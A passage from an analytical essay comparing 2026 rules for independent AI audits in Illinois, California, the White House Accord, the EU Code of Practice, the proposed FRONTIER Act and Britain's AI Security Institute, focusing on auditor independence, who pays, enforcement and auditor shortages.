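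The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. These auditors may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but those companies must not control them. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. If METR applied, the agency might have to consider the theft of METR's key as one such lapse.

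According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the law would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI. The final law instead has the existing agency consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, but their employers will have some influence over how the state defines a good auditor.

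A developer might pay for an audit under SB 813 to protect itself in court. If somebody sues over harm from its AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. This gives the developer a reason to seek a favourable report, but also to use a respected auditor, because a weak one may not impress a court.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering (text reproduced in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. This would probably include checking whether a developer follows the safety plan that California already requires, but not METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete.

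AB 1405 limits an auditor's other work for the developer more clearly than Illinois law does. A registered auditor may not accept a client if a financial, business or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own work. Goodfire could not audit a monitoring system it had built for OpenAI, and Accenture would have to show that its joint business group with Anthropic did not affect its judgement. The auditor also may not assign anyone who held a position of responsibility at the developer in the area under audit within the past 12 months.

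The rule for people moving the other way, from auditor to client, is weaker. An earlier version of the law would have banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version only forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the client a few days later.

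Neither California law expressly limits an auditor's work for the developer's competitors or requires an information barrier. An earlier version of AB 1405 banned disclosing confidential information, but the final text leaves out the ban. Shared providers can therefore register, and their clients will have to rely on contracts and other laws to protect their secrets.

AB 1405 does more than the Illinois law to punish bad auditors. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets notice and a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants answer to their own professional board instead. The audit report must list anything in its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. This information would be very useful to outsiders, but the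 auditor only has to give the report to the developer.

### The voluntary White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding.

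Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can pick its own auditor and decide how much that auditor sees. Because the Accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, some existing agreements may already satisfy it. The board committee is a useful addition that Illinois does not require. It receives the outside auditor's reports, so the auditor can raise a problem that executives would rather ignore.

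On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then. The Accord's auditors should therefore be in place a year before the first Illinois audits. That is fast, but companies with only four weeks to find an auditor are likely to turn to the same few providers.

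### Europe's exception for a shortage

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Signing the Code is one way for a company to show that it is doing so. Most of the leading American developers signed in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

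Under that chapter, a developer should have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to its own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, good information security and a commitment to protect the developer's secrets. A developer can go without them only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

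The second exception is sensible, because a model doesn't become more dangerous when all the evaluators are busy, and a bad evaluation could be worse than none. But a developer could offer such poor terms that every good evaluator declined, then claim that it found no one, so regulators would need to see the offer as well as the result of the search. SB 315 has no such exception, so an Illinois developer that could not find a good auditor would have to hire a poor one or break the law.

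The European Commission has stronger powers than Illinois. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do the work, in which case the developer does not choose its evaluator.

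### The federal FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law with stronger audit terms than those of Illinois. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would certify the auditors.

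The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and his colleagues introduced on 23 July, grew out of that draft. It would still require independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could get a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

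Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If a bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it. Trahan, a co-sponsor, will then be in the majority.

Trahan's office says the package would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it passed before 2028, the first Illinois audits might never take place in their present form. Illinois law already lets a developer comply by following designated federal rules instead, as long as those rules require audits that are at least as strict. The voluntary Accord would probably not qualify.

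The table sets out how the rules answer four questions about the auditor. For the federal proposal it uses the June draft.

| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can punish a bad audit | What happens if there are too few auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Usually the developer | Nobody under this law | The duty still applies |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | The state, by suspending or ending a designation | Developers can go without |
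| California AB 1405 | The developer | Usually the developer | The state, by removing the auditor from the register; the accountancy board for accountants | Unregistered auditors still may not do the work |
| White House Accord | The developer | Left open | Nobody | Left open |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Left open | The Commission can fine the developer but not the evaluator | The developer can proceed after a genuine search |
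| FRONTIER Act, June draft | The developer, from licensed auditors | The developer | Presumably the federal office, by withdrawing the licence | Licensing could shrink the pool further |

### How a duty can help the most lenient auditor

A compulsory audit strengthens a good auditor's position because the developer can't cancel it to avoid a difficult request. Suppose an auditor refuses to sign until she has interviewed the staff who monitor a training run. If the audit were voluntary, the company could end it there, but the Illinois law requires a signed report, so the company needs her signature unless another qualified auditor is free.

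But if another auditor is available, the law may mainly benefit the least demanding one. A developer that volunteers for an audit often wants to convince sceptical outsiders, so it has some reason to choose a strict auditor. One that is only obeying the law may just want sign-off. The audits in Gujarat were dishonest even though they were compulsory. In the incentive formula, a legal duty to have an audit reduces the auditor's risk of losing a client over a bad report only if it also makes the auditor hard to replace.

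In a hypothetical market of six developers, three want a thorough audit and three want none. Without a legal duty, the first three hire strict auditors and the others hire nobody. If the law requires audits, the other three all hire the most lenient auditor available. The share of developers audited rises from half to all, but the three that most need scrutiny now depend on the weakest auditor, and anything it misses could affect all three. The public may even be worse off than before if people trust the three new reports as much as the strict auditors' reports.

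The shortage of auditors can make a good auditor harder to replace, but it can also make regulators more willing to accept a poor one. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which took six people four months, gives a rough idea of how much work a serious audit might take. Auditing six developers on that scale once a year would need 12 people working full time. Auditing them twice a year, as in the June draft, would need 24, nearly as many as METR's whole technical staff. The field could probably manage the yearly audits if it stopped much of its other work, but twice-yearly audits would require many more trained people.

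Regulators could make leniency less advantageous by assigning auditors and rechecking their work, as in Gujarat, or by removing the worst auditors from the market. California's register and the licences in the June draft would make removal possible, but removal works only if someone looks for bad audits, and a register that relies on complaints may receive few. The developer has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor, and outsiders rarely see enough to recognise one. The auditor's own employees are best placed to report it, and AB 1405 protects them when they do.

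### Public money without a right of access

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, has tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The government funds the institute rather than charging developers fees, so a developer that dislikes its findings cannot take away its income.

However, developers take part voluntarily, and the institute cannot make them hand over a model. In 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release.

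A developer can have good reasons for such a decision. It may worry that the tester's systems are insecure, or think that tests of a very similar model are enough. It may also want to launch quickly or avoid an awkward finding. Anthropic's reasons matter much less for judging the arrangement than for judging Anthropic, because the institute had no power to insist, whatever they were. Tests after release can still find dangers, but by then customers are using the model and the developer has more to lose by withdrawing it.

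An evaluator can have financial independence without assured access, or the reverse. The British institute and METR do not need developers' fees, but a developer can refuse access to either of them. An auditor under the Illinois law has a right to see relevant documents while it has the job, but it depends on the developer to rehire it the next year. The European Commission comes closest to having both, since it doesn't depend on the developer's fees and can fine a developer that refuses access.

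A public institute can also face political pressure. The British government wants AI companies to invest in the country, and signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in February 2025. Ministers trying to attract a company might not welcome a damaging report about it from their own institute.

Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test the most capable models before release, with a minimum period of access and a fine for refusal. A developer with security concerns could ask for the tests to take place on its own premises, but could not refuse them. The institute would need enough staff to finish on time, since a backlog would delay every developer's releases. Developers would also all have to use the same institute, so a flaw in its tests could mislead all of them at once. They would still need to commission other tests, and outsiders would need to check the institute's.
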